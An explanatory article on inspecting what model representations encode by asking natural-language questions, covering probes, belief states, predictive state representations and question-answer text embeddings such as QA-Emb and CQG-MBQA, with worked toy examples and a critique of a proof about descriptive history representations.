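# Natural-language questions as a way to inspect what a model's representations encode

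## What does it mean to describe a representation by questions?

A neural network calculates an output, such as the next word or a label, from an input, such as a text or a picture. It does this in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These lists contain whatever the network has kept from its input, but people cannot read them. One way around this is to ask questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the door open?", and describe the numbers by the answers we can get from them.

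A representation is the internal summary that a model computes from its input and passes on. It is usually a list of numbers but sometimes a text, as when a system condenses a long shopping history into a paragraph about the customer. A latent vector is a representation made of numbers whose individual entries have no assigned meaning. An activation is the latent vector that a network produces at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In a language model, a position covers roughly a word or part of a word, so even a short sentence produces many activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, write the network as two functions applied in sequence, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where the representation is the intermediate result, z = f₁(x).

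For example, a toy room has three yes/no facts: whether the door is open, whether the lamp is on, and whether the box is full. Each is true half the time, independently of the others, so the eight possible rooms are equally likely. A model computes a representation from a picture of the room. The question set, meaning the natural-language questions that specify or examine a representation, contains "Is the door open?" and "Is the lamp on?" but no question about the box. Someone who has not seen the representation has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer to either question.

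A representation of a room could encode whether the door is open (D) and whether the lamp is lit (L), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It could store the pair (D, L) or the pair (D + L, D − L). With the second pair, an open door and a lit lamp give (2, 0), an open door alone gives (1, 1), a lit lamp alone gives (1, −1), and neither gives (0, 0). The four cases have different codes, so no information is lost, but neither number alone answers either question in every case. Half the sum of the two numbers gives D, and half their difference gives L. Real latent vectors often have thousands of entries, and they come without formulas for recovering the answers.

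### Probes and answerers

The usual way to look for such a recipe is to train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from a frozen representation, meaning that the network that produced it no longer changes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard set-up. The researcher takes an original model, such as one that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and records its representation at some layer. They then train a separate classifier, with its own dataset and labels, to predict something else from that representation, such as each word's part of speech. In the toy room, "half the sum of the two numbers" is a probe for the door.

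A probe is trained for one fixed question, so each new question requires training another probe. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this as an objection to standard probing, and adds that most probes read out a concept (*cat*) rather than a whole proposition (*the cat sat on the mat*).

An answerer is a model that takes a representation and a question and returns an answer, so one answerer can handle a whole set of questions. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) built one for a simulated agent that explores a room of coloured objects. Their answerer starts from the agent's internal state, takes in an English question and produces a one-word answer. The same network handles colours, counts and relations such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" This makes new questions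 easy to add, though people still have to come up with them.

### Building with questions, and questioning what is already there

Questions can be used at two stages. A designer can use them during training to build a representation. An answerer tries to answer the questions from the representation, and training uses its mistakes to update the model that produces the representation. If answers about the lamp keep coming out wrong, training pushes the model to include information about the lamp in the representation. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced summaries of past interaction that are trained this way.

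A researcher may also ask questions about a representation that a network learned for some other purpose. Das and colleagues rewarded their agent only for visiting objects, and let none of the answerer's training signal flow back into the agent. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, likewise trained models to answer free-form questions about another language model's activations.

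A designer can treat a wrong answer as a defect that more training may fix, but the same answer is ambiguous to someone examining a finished network. The network may not have kept the fact, or the answerer may have failed to extract it. A right answer about a lamp is more informative when the network wasn't trained to encode lamps, because there was less reason to expect it. Even then, the answer may not show that the network learned anything about lamps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a model of the world as "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input data.

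### Belief states

The idea of describing a summary by the questions it can answer is older than the neural networks it is now applied to. It comes from control theory, which had to deal with machines that can observe only part of their situation. A robot in an office building, for example, can lose track of where it is because many corridor junctions look alike and its wheels sometimes slip. It could store everything it has done and seen, but that record would keep growing. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the classical alternative, a belief state, which gives one probability for each state the world might be in. A belief state is therefore a list of answers to one form of question, "How likely is it that the world is in state s?"

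Their smallest example is a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. The agent starts with a belief of 0.333 in each of the three. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second step east, again with no goal in sight, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has observed the same thing each time, yet it now has good reason to think it is at the far end. The rule behind these numbers is

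b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

b is the old belief and b′ the new one, T is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O is the chance of observing o after arriving in s′. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The belief state is sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information needed for a stated purpose. Once the agent has it, the agent would learn nothing more about the current state of the world from past actions and observations, so it can discard the history.

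### Tests in place of hidden states

To write down a belief state, someone has to supply a list of the hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) avoids this by describing a system by what would happen if one took certain actions. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its answer is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a vector of such probabilities, p(h) = [P(t₁ | h), …, P(t_q | h)], where h is the history so far. The vector must be sufficient, meaning that the probability of every other test is a function of the probabilities in the vector.

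One example is a system with five states in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset performed at the right-hand end gives 1. The probability that a reset gives 1 is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed-length memory can track this probability exactly, because the last reset may be arbitrarily far back. It can be tracked exactly using the probabilities of success on two tests: "reset and see 1", and "float, see 0, then reset and see 1". These are 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. The second test is needed to distinguish these two situations because the first has the same probability in both.

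Updating just those two numbers requires a nonlinear rule. With linear rules, the paper's procedure finds five tests, and the paper proves that a linear version never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Somebody still has to find the right tests, which Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009) call the discovery problem in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*.

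Sutton and Tanner (2015) introduced this use of the word "question" in *Temporal-Difference Networks*, which splits a predictive system into two parts. A question network defines what each number is a prediction of, and an answer network computes the numbers. One node might predict the next value of a sensor bit, and another might predict the first node's next value, which is in effect a prediction of the bit two steps ahead. The question network sets the targets for learning but does not otherwise affect the computation. Sutton and Tanner also noticed that when predictions are built on other predictions, the resulting question can be well defined but very hard to put into words. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) applied question networks to deep reinforcement learning, where they again define what each prediction means.

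### The same content inside a latent vector

A person can say what each entry in a belief state or a vector of tests means. A neural network may hold the same information in a form that people can't read directly. In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict future images from its internal state and a planned series of actions. By the argument for predictive state representations, an internal state from which every such prediction can be made correctly must contain all the information in the belief state. But the network stores that information in a latent vector, so the researchers had to train a second network to read out the belief.

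Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, show something similar. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. A linear regression on its 64-number activations recovered the correct belief over the three states. In another process, where different beliefs can lead to the same next-symbol prediction, distances between activations correlated much more strongly with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

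In the toy room, the way a belief is divided into questions changes how many numbers are needed to describe it. A full belief state gives a probability for each of the eight possible rooms. These must add up to one, so seven of them are free. Three separate questions, about the door, the lamp and the box, need only three numbers. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out this reduction in general and tested whether it occurs in trained networks. They ran five hidden processes at once, for which a joint belief takes 242 dimensions and separate beliefs take 10. The trained transformer's activations settled at about ten dimensions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same separation for agents that react to one another. When they overwrote the belief about one agent, the network's predictions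 shifted to match, though this did not work for every process they tried.

Separate answers can miss information when facts depend on each other. Suppose a representation encodes that exactly one of "the door is open" and "the lamp is on" is true, but not which. The best answer to each question is then a probability of 0.5, the same as if the representation encoded nothing about either. Only a further question, such as "Do both questions have the same answer?", would reveal the relationship.

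### From tests to sentences

Formal semantics offers a similar description. The information state of a conversation is the set of situations consistent with everything said so far. "The door is open" cuts the eight toy rooms to four. The door proposition is true in all four, while the lamp and box propositions are each true in some and false in others, so they are unknown. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) characterise an information state by the label (true, false or unknown) that it gives to every proposition. They looked for those labels in the representations of language models, using a probe that takes the proposition, worded in English, as one of its inputs.

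Tennenholtz and colleagues describe belief states and predictive state representations in the same form: a set of questions, a set of possible answers, and a function that gives the answers for any history. The questions are the hidden states for a belief state, and tests, which are strings of actions and sensor readings, for a predictive state representation. The form also allows questions written as sentences.

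A question in English can cover more than a single test. Looking at a lamp's bulb, touching it and reading the electricity meter are different tests, but "Is the lamp on?" covers them all. Questions can also be about the past, or about something as diffuse as a customer's taste. However, while we can check a test's predicted result by performing the test, checking an English answer requires labels from a simulator, a person or another model, and some agreement on what the words mean. We also lose the guarantee about how many tests are needed, because no theorem provides a short list of English questions that is sure to suffice. Tennenholtz and colleagues admit that sufficient questions can be hard to design.

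The entries of a predictive state representation are the answers to its core tests, so there is nothing to decode. When the question is a sentence about a latent vector, a separate answerer has to produce the answer, and this is the most important difference for inspection. The answerer is often a language model with plenty of knowledge of its own, so a correct answer depends on both that model and the one being inspected.

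### Four claims behind one correct answer

Suppose an answerer receives the representation of a room, returns "yes" to "Is the door open?", and the door is indeed open. People may take that answer to support any of four claims:

1. The answer is decodable. Some answerer, given the representation, can return the correct answer for inputs that played no part in its training.
2. The answer came from the representation. What the representation carries about this particular input produced it, and not the answerer's general knowledge or a hint in the wording of the question.
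3. The representation holds nothing else relevant. Beyond the answers to the question set, it carries no information that bears on the purpose at hand.
4. The model uses the information. The rest of the model's calculation depends on it, so that a deliberate change to it in the representation would change the model's behaviour as predicted.

Philosophers and engineers have both insisted on asking whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Belinkov points out that a probe's success doesn't show that the original model uses what the probe finds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the philosopher Harding sets three criteria for calling a pattern of activations a representation, one of which is that the system uses it.

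Even in the toy room, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a network's only job is to report whether the room is lit. Its representation is three numbers that copy the states of the door, the lamp and the box, and its last layer reads only the lamp's number. An answerer that looks up the door's number is always right about the door, and its answer comes from the representation, since without that number it could only guess. But the representation also encodes the box, which none of the questions cover. And changing the door's number from 1 to 0 changes the answerer's answer but not the network's report.

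## Why is a list of answers easier to inspect than a vector?

Training corrects only a network's outputs, and a network can produce the same outputs from infinitely many different sets of internal numbers. It therefore may not store the door, the lamp and the box as three separate numbers, which anyone who knew the order could read.

### The same behaviour from different numbers

Suppose one layer produces a latent vector z, and the next layer begins by multiplying z by a matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix A, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Now change the network in two places. Make the earlier layer produce Az instead of z, and make the later layer multiply by WA⁻¹ instead of W. The later layer then computes

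(WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz

which is exactly what it computed before. The network's output is the same for every input, but every entry of the vector may be different.

In the toy room, let D again be 1 if the door is open and L be 1 if the lamp is lit, and suppose the network only has to output L. If its representation is (D, L), the next layer can use the weights (0, 1). If A changes the representation to (3D + L, 2D + L), the next layer can use the weights (−2, 3) instead, because −2(3D + L) + 3(2D + L) = L.

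| Room | Original vector | New vector | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, lamp on | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Door open, lamp off | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 0 |
| Door closed, lamp on | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Door closed, lamp off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The vector (1, 1) stands for an open door and a lit lamp in the original network, but for a closed door and a lit lamp in the altered one. Someone who found (1, 1) among a network's activations could not tell from the numbers whether the door was open.

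This freedom is limited because many layers apply a rule to each entry separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Mixing the entries before such a step would change the result, so we can only reorder them or multiply them by positive numbers. The network's design therefore distinguishes individual entries from mixtures of them, but we still can't tell from the design what each entry means.

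The same problem arises when we compare networks. Two networks trained separately on the same pictures might produce identical outputs while their latent vectors differ by some unknown A or have different lengths. We have no reason to expect the seventh entry of one vector to correspond to the seventh entry of the other.

### An answer can be right or wrong

The answer "yes" to "Is the door open?" is correct if and only if the door is open. This truth condition depends on the room, so changing the network's coordinates doesn't affect it. With the altered network, an answerer would have to subtract the second number from the first instead of just reading the first, but the correct answer would be the same.

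A person who knows nothing about the network can check the answer to "Is the door open?" by looking at the door. If the door is ajar, two people may disagree about whether "yes" is right, but they can say what they disagree about and agree on a definition of "open". They can also ask two models the same question and compare the answers, even if the models' latent vectors have nothing in common.

The answers may still be wrong, miss something important, or take longer to read than anyone has time for. Researchers have measured some of these practical problems by building representations out of answers.

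### Predicting brain activity with 29 questions

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can compare it with other texts or make predictions from it. Most embeddings are latent vectors, but in a question-answer embedding, each entry is the answer to a fixed yes/no question about the text, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called QA-Emb in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* and used it to predict brain activity. Their data came from three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks activity in about 100,000 small regions of the brain called voxels. They predicted the activity in each voxel from the words the person had just heard.

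To get the questions, the researchers gave six prompts to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. One prompt asked it to draw on the neuroscience literature, and another included sentences from the stories. This gave them 674 questions. Two smaller language models then answered every question about the ten words leading up to each moment in a story, and the researchers averaged their answers. Finally, a linear regression predicted the activity in each voxel as a weighted sum:

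predicted activity = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_d a_d

Here a₁ is the answer to the first question, θ₁ is that voxel's weight for it, and d is the number of questions. The regression penalises large weights and allows for the delay between hearing a word and the brain response measured in the scanner. The language models that answer the questions don't change, so training the embedding just means choosing questions.

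No one can list all possible yes/no questions to search for the set that predicts best, so Benara and colleagues started with the 674 questions and pruned them with an elastic net. This form of regression penalises both the absolute size of the weights and their squares. As the penalty grows, the weights of redundant or uninformative questions fall to exactly zero, which removes those questions from the set.

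One pruned model had 29 questions. On two stories kept back for testing, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.122 with the recorded activity of one of the three listeners. For the same listener, Eng1000, an older readable representation, reached 0.118 with 985 features, each based on how often words occur near a particular word. The full set of questions and BERT, an opaque language-model embedding, each reached about 0.14 for this listener.

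Averaged over all three people, the full set reached a correlation of 0.116, which was 26% better than Eng1000, 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best embedding from the larger LLaMA language models. These correlations are low in absolute terms, partly because they average over the whole brain, including regions that respond little to language.

The 29 questions fit on one page, and problems with them are easy to spot. The question with the largest average weight is "Is the sentence expressing skepticism or disbelief towards something or someone?" Two questions at the bottom are almost identical, one asking whether the sentence *mentions* a specific location or place and the other whether it *references* one. Three more are about dialogue. No one could find this duplication by looking at the entries of a latent vector.

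Duplication also makes the weights harder to interpret. If two questions nearly always get the same answer, the regression can split the weight between them in many ways with almost no effect on its predictions. The two questions about places have importance scores of 0.547 and 0.545, on a scale where the question about skepticism scores 1. If their weights usually have the same sign, a single question about places might have ranked first instead of last.

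### What the answers describe, and what the weights describe

In QA-Emb, a language model answers questions about ten words of a story without access to anyone's brain, so a correct answer is not evidence that the brain encodes what the question asks about. That evidence comes from the weights, where a positive weight for a question means that a voxel's activity tends to be higher when the answer is "yes" and the other answers are the same.

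Some of the weights match what neuroscientists already knew. The question about physical environments has high weights in areas known to respond to places, and the question about grammatical complexity has high weights in a pattern much like the brain's language network. But the question about physical actions has its strongest weights in the right half of the brain, which earlier research gives little reason to expect. Benara and colleagues suggest using the method on language models too, with the regression predicting activations instead of voxels.

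*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by turning theories into questions. For example, the theory that some brain areas respond selectively to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?" The model uses 35 questions. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, a summary of this research, notes that the model is small enough to show in full as a list of questions and a map of their weights.

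However, the change-of-coordinates argument also applies to those weights. In a peer review of the 35-question model, published in *Open reviews* (2026), the reviewer notes that rotating the questions, so that each new feature is a mixture of the old ones, would change the weights and their apparent meaning but leave the predictions the same. The reviewer considers the 35 questions one convenient view of what a voxel encodes and sees no reason to think the brain is organised around them.

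The toy room shows how this can mislead. If we predict the output of the network that outputs L from the answers to "Is the door open?" (D) and "Is the lamp on?" (L), the weights are 0 and 1. If we replace the lamp question with "How many of these two things are true: the door is open, the lamp is on?", the answer to the new question is D + L, and the weights become −1 and 1, because (D + L) − D = L. Both sets of questions are readable and predict the output perfectly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the weight of −1 that an open door makes the network less likely to report a lit lamp. Checking the answers would not expose this mistake, because they are all correct.

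The reviewer found a similar puzzle in the brain maps. Visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, although the participants were only listening. It is unclear what we can infer about those areas from these weights.

The review also questions whether readable questions predict better than opaque embeddings. Microsoft's summary reports that the 35 questions beat existing baselines both in the scanner and in electrocorticography, which records from electrodes on the brain's surface. According to the review, the questions alone were among the weakest predictors of the electrode data and did much better once the researchers added features of the sound. Even in the scanner data, the opaque embedding was clearly better for one of the three people. The reviewer suggests using the same selection procedure to reduce an opaque embedding to 35 numbers. If those 35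 numbers predicted equally well when training data was scarce, the questions' advantage there would come from using few features rather than from being readable.

### Questions for any text

A short list of questions can be enough for a single task, but in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted one list that would work for comparing, grouping and searching texts of every kind. They found that QA-Emb often generated questions so generic that the answer was "yes" for too many texts. Their alternative, CQG-MBQA, prompts a language model to write questions that distinguish one group of texts from similar groups.

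For example, the question "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from sharks, rays, giraffes and deer. "Does it live in water?" doesn't separate them from sharks and rays, and "Is it a mammal?" doesn't separate them from giraffes and deer. The echolocation question can also be useful for animals outside these groups, such as bats.

To do this at scale, the researchers put 6.8 million texts through AnglE, an existing opaque text encoder, and sorted the resulting vectors into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed a language model 6 texts from inside it, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. They asked for ten questions with the answer "yes" for all of the first group and "no" for all the others. They then tested each question on a new sample and scored it:

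quality = share of "yes" answers inside the cluster − share of "yes" answers outside it

A question that gets "yes" for four of five texts inside the cluster and one of five outside has a quality of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A question that always gets "yes" scores 0, even if every answer is true. The researchers used five texts of each kind, so scores can only change in steps of 0.2. That is enough to discard bad questions but too coarse to rank the good ones precisely. They kept up to four questions per cluster and removed near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

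Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a standard collection would cost $244,551, even with the cheap language model GPT-4o-mini. They instead collected GPT-4o-mini's answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small classifier for each question to imitate them. AnglE turns a text into a latent vector, and each classifier uses that vector to estimate the probability of "yes". Any probability above a threshold, normally 0.5, becomes a 1. Answering all the questions for the whole collection this way costs about $41.

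AnglE stays frozen throughout, so these classifiers are probes, and the readable list still depends on an opaque vector. If the vector lacks some detail of the text, the classifier can only predict that detail from others that tend to occur with it. The probabilities might also encode more information than a yes or no, which is known as leakage.

### What 96% accuracy means

On texts not used in training, the classifiers gave the same answer as GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. At that rate, about 400 of the 10,000 answers for each text would differ from GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" to 88% of the questions in the test, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

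How often a "yes" is right matters more for inspection, because readers use the "yes" answers to see what a text is about. Sun and colleagues report a precision of 0.74 on "yes", so about one "yes" in four was wrong. Recall was 0.97, so the classifiers found nearly all the questions to which GPT-4o-mini had answered "yes".

For a text with 10,000 questions and the same mix of answers as in the test, the correct answer would be "yes" to about 1,175 questions. The classifiers would find about 1,140 of these and miss about 35, but they would also wrongly answer "yes" to about 400 others. More than nine in ten of their errors would therefore be false "yes" answers.

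Precision may be lower in ordinary use, because half of the sampled texts for each question came from the cluster that inspired it, where "yes" should be more common. If the true answer were "yes" for only 500 of the 10,000 questions, the same error rates would give about 485 correct "yes" answers and 430 false ones.

The 96% also measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which itself makes mistakes. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 sets of texts with known answers. The models were fairly accurate on average but close to chance at judging whether a text was about mathematics research. They answered "yes" for most of the texts that should have got a "no", which came from other quantitative fields.

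One of Sun and colleagues' examples has an error that any reader can catch without knowing anything about AnglE. It compares the titles of two medical papers, one on cocoa and one on dark chocolate. The cocoa title says that consuming cocoa flavanols improves cognitive function and blood pressure in elderly people, but the answer for it to "Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health?" is "no".

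The answers need checking even when they produce good predictions. Benara and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate a language model's answers, and it matched only 88.5% of them on the test stories. Yet using the small model's answers lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines many answers, so individual mistakes have little effect on it, but they matter much more to someone reading the answers one at a time.

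### How much there is to read

When a question-answer embedding rates two texts as similar, the explanation is the list of questions to which both got a "yes". Sun and colleagues use the length of this list as a measure of the effort needed to read it, which they call cognitive load. For two vectors of 0s and 1s, u and v, it is

cognitive load = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_m v_m

where m is the number of questions. Each term is 1 if both texts got a "yes" to that question and 0 otherwise.

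On standard sets of sentence pairs, CQG-MBQA answered "yes" for both sentences on an average of 449 questions per pair. A comparison set of 10,654 questions, generated in the style of QA-Emb but adapted to general texts, averaged 1,467. At five seconds per question, a reader trying to understand one similarity score would need about 37 minutes to get through 449 questions and about two hours for 1,467. Some of the answers would also be wrong. If a "yes" was right 74% of the time and errors were independent between the two sentences, both answers would be right for only about 55% of these questions.

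Raising the threshold for a "yes" shortens the list but makes the similarity scores less accurate. Using fewer questions also shortens it, and accuracy improves little beyond about 3,000 questions. The measure doesn't count questions on which the two texts differ, and it doesn't test whether people understand the explanation.

Knowing the task in advance helps, because irrelevant questions can be dropped. Benara and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 general questions and asked it to pick the ones relevant to a particular collection, such as film reviews. It kept about 26 on average. The shorter embeddings also separated the categories better, and the average separation score rose from 0.095 to 0.191.

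### Merging specific questions into general ones

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, tried to shorten the list without discarding the specific questions. They divided the same kind of text collection into 40 large clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five until they had four levels, with nearly 5,000 clusters at the lowest. They used Sun and colleagues' method to generate questions for the clusters at every level, including 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

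Each specific question then gets a more general "parent" from the level above. A language model rewrites the questions as statements, and a second model estimates how likely the specific statement is to imply each general one from the parent cluster. The general question with the highest probability becomes the parent. When two texts share several "yes" answers with the same parent, the reader sees the parent once instead of each specific question.

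For example, two texts about low blood pressure both got a "yes" to "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" and to a question about use in coursework. Instead of these two questions, the reader sees one about whether the article is concerned with enhancing understanding or skills.

Merging questions shortens the list most at the deepest level, where there are the most to merge. It doesn't affect the accuracy of the embedding, because the computer still compares texts using the specific answers. The reader therefore sees a coarser description than the one that produced the score.

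The replacement can also be wrong. In the same example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but a history lesson has an educational context and need not discuss anatomy. Oda and colleagues report that, for many pairs of levels, the specific question implied the general one with a probability above 50% in more than 67% of cases, so many replacements may still not follow. The "yes" to the general question is inferred from the "yes" to the specific one, without a model checking it against the text.

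A user can also build the embedding entirely from general questions. The table gives Oda and colleagues' average scores for each level at a threshold of 0.5, along with scores for CQG-MBQA and AnglE. Similarity measures agreement with human ratings of sentence pairs, clustering measures how well groups match known categories, and search measures how high relevant documents rank in the top ten. Higher scores are better in every column.

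| Embedding | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, most general questions | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| Level 2 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4, most specific questions | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| CQG-MBQA, as first published | 77.60 | 35.48 | 29.97 |
| AnglE, opaque | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Going from the fourth level to the third removes about three-quarters of the questions and lowers the similarity score by only half a point. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise. The search score drops by over four points, however, and the most general questions are almost useless for search.

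Deeper levels have an advantage in these scores because they have more questions. When Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions, general questions did about as well as specific ones on similarity at a low threshold and better at a high one. At a high threshold, specific questions nearly always get a "no", which reveals little about a text. The researchers inspected only a sample of the questions by hand and say a fuller human evaluation is still needed.

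### The cost in accuracy

CQG-MBQA's classifiers produce yes/no answers from AnglE's vectors, so comparing the two shows how much accuracy the conversion loses. Similarity falls by about 8 points, clustering by about 7 and search by 26, so the answers leave out useful information that the vectors contain.

BM25, an older search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, is also easy to inspect, since anyone can see whether a document contains the word "cocoa". It reaches 43.23 on the same tests, so readability alone doesn't explain the large loss in search. The 9,614 questions seem poorly suited to finding one particular document, where names and exact terms often matter more than general topics. Benara and colleagues got their best search results by combining BM25 with QA-Emb. On their own test, where a perfect score is 1, the combination scored 0.80, BM25 alone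 0.77 and QA-Emb alone 0.45.

Another way to recover accuracy is to give up yes/no answers. In *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025), each entry of the embedding is a text's similarity to one of 500 "anchor" texts, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. With AnglE as the encoder, LDIR scored 82.82 on similarity and 46.68 on search, much closer to the opaque embedding's scores than CQG-MBQA's were. The entries depend only on the angles between vectors, so they stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together.

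Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similarities to anchor texts are less direct and explicit than answers to questions. Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.83 to the anchor "The seaside at night is very quiet." This gives the reader some idea of the text, but the text could be about the sea, the night or silence. If someone thinks the number should be 0.6, no fact about the text would settle the disagreement.

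## How can a representation be trained to hold the answers to chosen questions?

A question-answer embedding stores one answer per entry, so every extra question makes it longer. A designer can instead store a short summary and train it so that an answerer can work out the answers from the summary alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues call such a summary of past interaction a descriptive history representation (DHR). Their main example is a recommender for films or clothes. Its history is a list of items with the user's ratings, and its summary is a paragraph about the user's taste.

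### What the summary has to do

The definition starts from a question-answer space, the same form that describes belief states. It consists of questions, answers and an answer function, ν(h, q), which gives the probability of each answer to question q after history h. The function gives probabilities because a history rarely determines the future. For example, someone who has enjoyed three westerns might have a 0.8 probability of preferring the next western to a musical.

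The designer also needs a purpose, f, which is a quantity to predict from the history. For a system that acts, f is usually the total future reward from following a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Each history h has a set of sufficient questions, Q*(h), which together with their answers must determine f.

An encoder is the model that turns the history h into a summary z. The summary is a DHR if some answerer can match the answer function on every sufficient question:

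answerer(z, q) = ν(h, q) for every history h and every q in Q*(h)

This condition sets only a lower limit on what z contains. An encoder that copied the whole history into z would satisfy it, because the answerer could then work out anything that follows from the history. In the experiments, the encoder has to be selective only because its profiles can't exceed 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

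### Training with hindsight

To train a summary, someone has to supply questions with known answers. Tennenholtz and colleagues get them by waiting. Once a user's record is complete, they cut it at some point and treat everything after the cut as the future. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. A question generator looks at both the history and the future. If the user later gave film A five stars and film B two, it can ask which of the two the user would prefer, and it knows that the answer is A.
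2. The encoder sees only the history and writes a summary.
3. The answerer sees only the summary and the question, and gives an answer.
4. A decision agent, which also sees only the summary, recommends an item and earns a reward that depends on how the user rated it.
5. The answers and the recommendation provide the rewards for updating the models.

The question generator is needed only during training. In these experiments it was a program that filled hand-written templates with items from each user's future, though the researchers suggest a model could eventually learn to find difficult questions.

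The models share one objective:

maximise (1 − λ) × V − λ × D(true answers, predicted answers)

V is the expected total reward from the decision agent's choices. D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between acting well and answering well.

The divergence is hard to calculate directly. Some questions ask for a whole product review in the user's style, and nobody can list every possible review with its probability. The researchers only have samples, namely what the user really wrote and what the answerer produced. They therefore train a discriminator, a further model that takes a history, a question and an answer, and gives the answer a score. It learns to score true answers high and the answerer's answers low. For the divergence they use by default, the total variation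 distance,

D = the largest possible value of (average score of true answers − average score of predicted answers)

where scores must lie between −½ and ½.

Suppose users with a certain history prefer film A to film B 80% of the time, but the answerer picks A only half the time. The best discriminator gives A a score of ½ and B a score of −½. True answers then score 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½ = 0.3 on average and the answerer's answers score 0, so the distance is 0.3. The answerer's reward is the score of its answer, so it learns to pick A more often. If it starts picking A more than 80% of the time, the best discriminator reverses its scores and the answerer learns to pick A less often.

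The encoder's reward combines the two signals, with weight 1 − λ on the recommendation and λ on the answers. The published default for λ is 0.01, which gives the recommendation 99 times the weight of the answers, although the effect also depends on the scale of each reward. None of the published comparisons varies λ, so it is hard to know how much the questions change a trained profile from what the recommendation reward alone would have produced.

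### Does answering the questions make a summary sufficient?

Tennenholtz and colleagues state a theorem that every DHR is sufficient for the purpose f. If the theorem holds, a designer who has found sufficient questions and trained a summary to answer them can discard the history. But their proof has a gap, which we can see with two histories in the toy room.

Suppose only two histories are possible. One ends with the door open and the lamp off, and the other ends with the door closed and the lamp on. The goal is to predict whether an agent that walks to the door can leave.

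| History | Its sufficient question | Answer | Can the agent leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Is the door open? | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Is the lamp on? | Yes | No |

Each history has its own question set, as the definition allows. The question and its answer together identify which history occurred, and therefore whether the agent can leave, so both question sets are sufficient.

Suppose the encoder gives both histories the same summary z, and the answerer outputs "yes" to both questions. The definition requires only the answer about the door after the first history and only the answer about the lamp after the second, and "yes" is correct in both cases. The summary is therefore a DHR, but no one can tell from it whether the agent can leave, because it doesn't record which question was relevant.

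The published proof excludes this case by assuming that two histories with the same summary always have the same set of sufficient questions. This assumption doesn't follow from the definition of a DHR.

One way to close the gap is to use a single question set Q* for every history. Then

f(h) = F(the answers ν(h, q) for q in Q*) = F(the answers answerer(z, q) for q in Q*)

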